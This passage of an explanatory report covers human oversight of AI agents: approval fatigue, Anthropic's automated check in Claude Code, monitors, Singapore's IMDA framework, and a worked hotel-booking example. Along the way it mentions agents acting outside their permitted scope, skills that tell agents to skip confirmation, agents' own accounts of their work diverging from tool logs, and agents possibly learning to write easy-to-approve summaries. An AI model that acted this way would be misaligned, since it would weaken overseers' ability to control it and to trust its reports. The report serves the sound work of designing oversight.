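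Users may also give an agent work they couldn't do themselves. IMDA mentions people who have an agent write software but don't know enough engineering to tell whether the result is robust. The user is often the only person checking the work, even though she also wants it finished.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents had acted outside their permitted scope.

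### How developers oversee coding agents

Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of what researchers know about overseeing agents comes from them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

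The developers began overseeing the agent before it did any work. Some spent a lot of time setting limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. They then planned the task with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces to contain any mistakes. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into reviewing the finished code, which was hard because they hadn't written it. When they asked the agent to fix something, they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts.

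To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable description of what it had done.
- If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct.
- They skimmed the agent's outputs and explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

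Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but some are much better than others. Tests are good evidence if someone other than the agent has written or checked them. A plan shows only what the agent was going to do. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is the riskiest shortcut, because the developer is least likely to notice a mistake there.

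The study relied on 17 developers' descriptions of their own habits, so it can't show how common these shortcuts are or how many errors they let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which the researchers think is why they seldom watched the agents work. That reason doesn't apply to agents that run for hours.

Anthropic's study shows what a much larger group did. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at that time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

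Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks.

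In data from the public API, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is a useful safeguard when the agent is unsure, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

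### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A more direct experiment involved 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused only 13.6% of the time. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. It reads each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

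The testers would have added little to the automated check. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, and 110 would have got past both.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who approve without reading reach their 50th request sooner.

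Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default for most of its subscribers in August 2026. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The comparison includes the check's detection rate but not its false override rate.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But sessions were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have involved different kinds of work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

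Users push back when they have something substantial to judge. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in one, because some probably just preferred a different approach.

Human control can also weaken before a user sees any request for approval. Agents can be given add-on instructions called "skills". *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) reports that, of 1.53 million English-language skills, about one in 17 contains a directive that loosens human control, such as telling the agent to skip confirmation.

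### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is more fundamental than tiredness, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also worked on the interview study.

They argue that an agent produces more material than users can follow, so users fall back on quick judgements. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice and lose track of the situation, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. If a company then trains its system on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

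Mitchell and colleagues propose many of the same remedies that apply to caseworkers who review single decisions: recording their own view first, practising without AI, taking breaks and gaining nothing from approving. For agents, they also recommend choosing carefully which actions need approval and grouping related actions into one review. A deployer can plant errors for the user to find, and can also give the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports that it failed.

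Anthropic makes the best counter-argument, which is that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argues that people should instead be in a position to intervene. Its experienced users intervened more often than its new ones, which suggests that using agents hadn't made them passive. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents can work without interruption, but the testers' approval of most of the dangerous commands supports its case against constant approvals.

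Mitchell and colleagues largely agree on that point, since they also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it. The disagreement is about whether people will stay alert once the requests stop. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

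Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Much of the evidence for a lasting loss of ability comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from developers' own accounts. The paper describes the feedback into training as a possibility but hasn't measured it. Anthropic's argument relies on experienced users who let the agent run and watch for trouble, but its experiment tested people who were approving requests. A useful experiment would plant errors in long sessions and compare how many of them new and experienced users catch.

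### What people want from agents

There is less survey evidence on agents than on AI in health care. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than a thousand people in many countries. The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the survey and published the report, campaigns for the public to have a say in how AI develops. The survey's findings feed into a Stanford University forum whose partners include Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

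About eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if asking made the agents slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. Three quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds were very important when AI makes a financial mistake. The summary includes little detail on how the organisation chose its respondents or worded its questions.

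The polling company Censuswide asked 2,000 British adults how much control they would give an AI agent. According to TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*, 27% preferred AI to prepare things and wait for approval. Another 23% would let it do routine tasks but wanted to approve important ones, and 34% wouldn't be comfortable with any AI control. The article doesn't name who commissioned the survey, though it quotes a lawyer at Punter Southall who calls the survey important for the debate on liability.

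A large group of people want to approve important steps, but they didn't ask to approve all 40 actions in a hotel booking. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would accept a slower agent than to read its requests all afternoon, and the 97% approval rate suggests that many people don't read them. An agent that made a few requests about important steps would come closer to what respondents asked for.

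Refunds and human help matter just as much, because some errors will get past any check. They matter most to people who are never asked to approve the agent's actions. Respondents in both surveys mainly imagined an agent that worked for them, but the family in the hotel has no control over the agent and depends on someone at the agency to fix a bad booking.

People also tend to hold the company that built the AI responsible, as 40% did for "rogue" AI in the British survey. But the lawyer TechRadar quotes warns that users will usually be responsible for what their AI does. An agency that expects the provider to pay for a wrong booking should get that commitment in writing.

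### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Stops single serious actions in short tasks | People start approving by habit |
| Approval of a plan | Catches a misunderstood goal early | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Limits on access and spending | Caps the damage even if nobody is watching | Allows any mistake within the limits |
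| Pause before irreversible steps | Saves attention for payments, deletions and messages | Misses steps that nobody listed as irreversible |
| Logs with later review | Finds patterns in frequent actions that staff can reverse | Comes too late for harm already done |
| Automated monitor that refers cases to people | Keeps up with fast work | Misses some dangerous actions |

Limits should come first because they don't depend on anyone's attention. They work best when software enforces them. An agent might open bank details even if it has been instructed not to, but it can't if it has no access to them. IMDA prefers this kind of limit for the same reason.

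The other designs mostly guard against different failures, so a deployer will usually need several. Showing a plan first and pausing before payment work well together, because the person can compare the plan with what the agent is about to do. Logs should come from the tools the agent used rather than from the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking that account against the raw logs, because the two can differ.

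An automated monitor needs someone to handle the cases it refers. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then, the user may not have looked at the work for an hour, so the request has to explain what the agent was trying to do and why the check stopped it.

### What Singapore advises

Singapore launched its non-binding framework for agents in January 2026. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

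IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, the organisation can ask the person to write a reason before approving or rejecting.

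The framework also recommends checking the people who approve an agent's actions. Organisations can track how often approvers reject or change actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA suggests that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but to be sure, an organisation would need to plant errors and see whether approvers catch them, as with caseworkers. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it by default.

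Several companies describe their own systems in the framework. Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. It sorted the types of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether human review was realistic:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with an audit of some cases every two weeks |
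| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Sorting tasks this way is sensible, but undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. If the agent gave the wrong person access to a confidential folder, staff could withdraw the access two weeks later, but the person might have copied everything by then.

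Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an AI agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total payment, and the hardware blocks anything above it. This would stop a disastrous overpayment, but not a payment to the wrong employee that stayed below the ceiling. Neither company's account includes the number of errors its design has caught.

### One hotel booking from start to finish

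The benefits agency's housing officer has £600 for five nights, from 3 to 8 March. The agency gives the AI agent a virtual payment card that holds £600 and expires at midnight. The limit applies to the total, because a limit of £200 per payment wouldn't stop the agent from spending £800 in four payments. The agent can read the family's size, dates and needs but not their medical notes or bank details. It can email only the hotel and the officer.

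Before it searches, the agent shows the officer a short plan: two adults and two children, 3 to 8 March, within two miles of the school, with free cancellation. She adds that the room must be step-free, because the mother mentioned on the phone that one child uses a wheelchair. The file doesn't mention the wheelchair, so neither the agent nor an automated check could have caught the omission.

The agent then searches for hotels and compares them without asking her about each page. She can safely let it do this because it is only reading information. A monitor would alert her if the agent tried to open another family's file.

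The agent has to stop before it pays. The approval screen takes its details from the hotel's booking page, not from the agent's summary, and compares them with the plan. It highlights that check-in is on 4 March instead of 3 March, so the officer sends the booking back. She might have missed the wrong date in a paragraph of text, and the family would then have had nowhere to sleep on 3 March.

On the second attempt the dates are right and the price is £570, but the only step-free room is non-refundable. Software can flag this but can't decide whether the risk is worth taking. The officer phones the hotel to check that a wheelchair fits through the bathroom door, then approves the payment.

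Afterwards, the family gets a number to call if something is wrong with the room. Whoever answers can move them and charge the agency. The agency also reviews a random sample of bookings each week.

Suppose the office makes 25 bookings a day. If officers had to approve all 40 actions in each booking, they would have 1,000 requests a day, which would take about 2 hours 47 minutes at 10 seconds each. If they approved only the plan and the payment for each booking, they would have 50 requests and could spend 3 minutes 20 seconds on each in the same total time.

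If no officer is available at nine in the evening, following IMDA's rule of refusing by default would block the payment, which protects the agency's money but leaves the family on the street. It would be safer to let the agent reserve a room that the agency can cancel free of charge, and have it alert an officer on night duty.

The agency can test the payment check by giving officers some invented bookings with the wrong dates or a room up a flight of stairs. If officers keep missing wrong dates even when the screen highlights them, the software should block those bookings itself.
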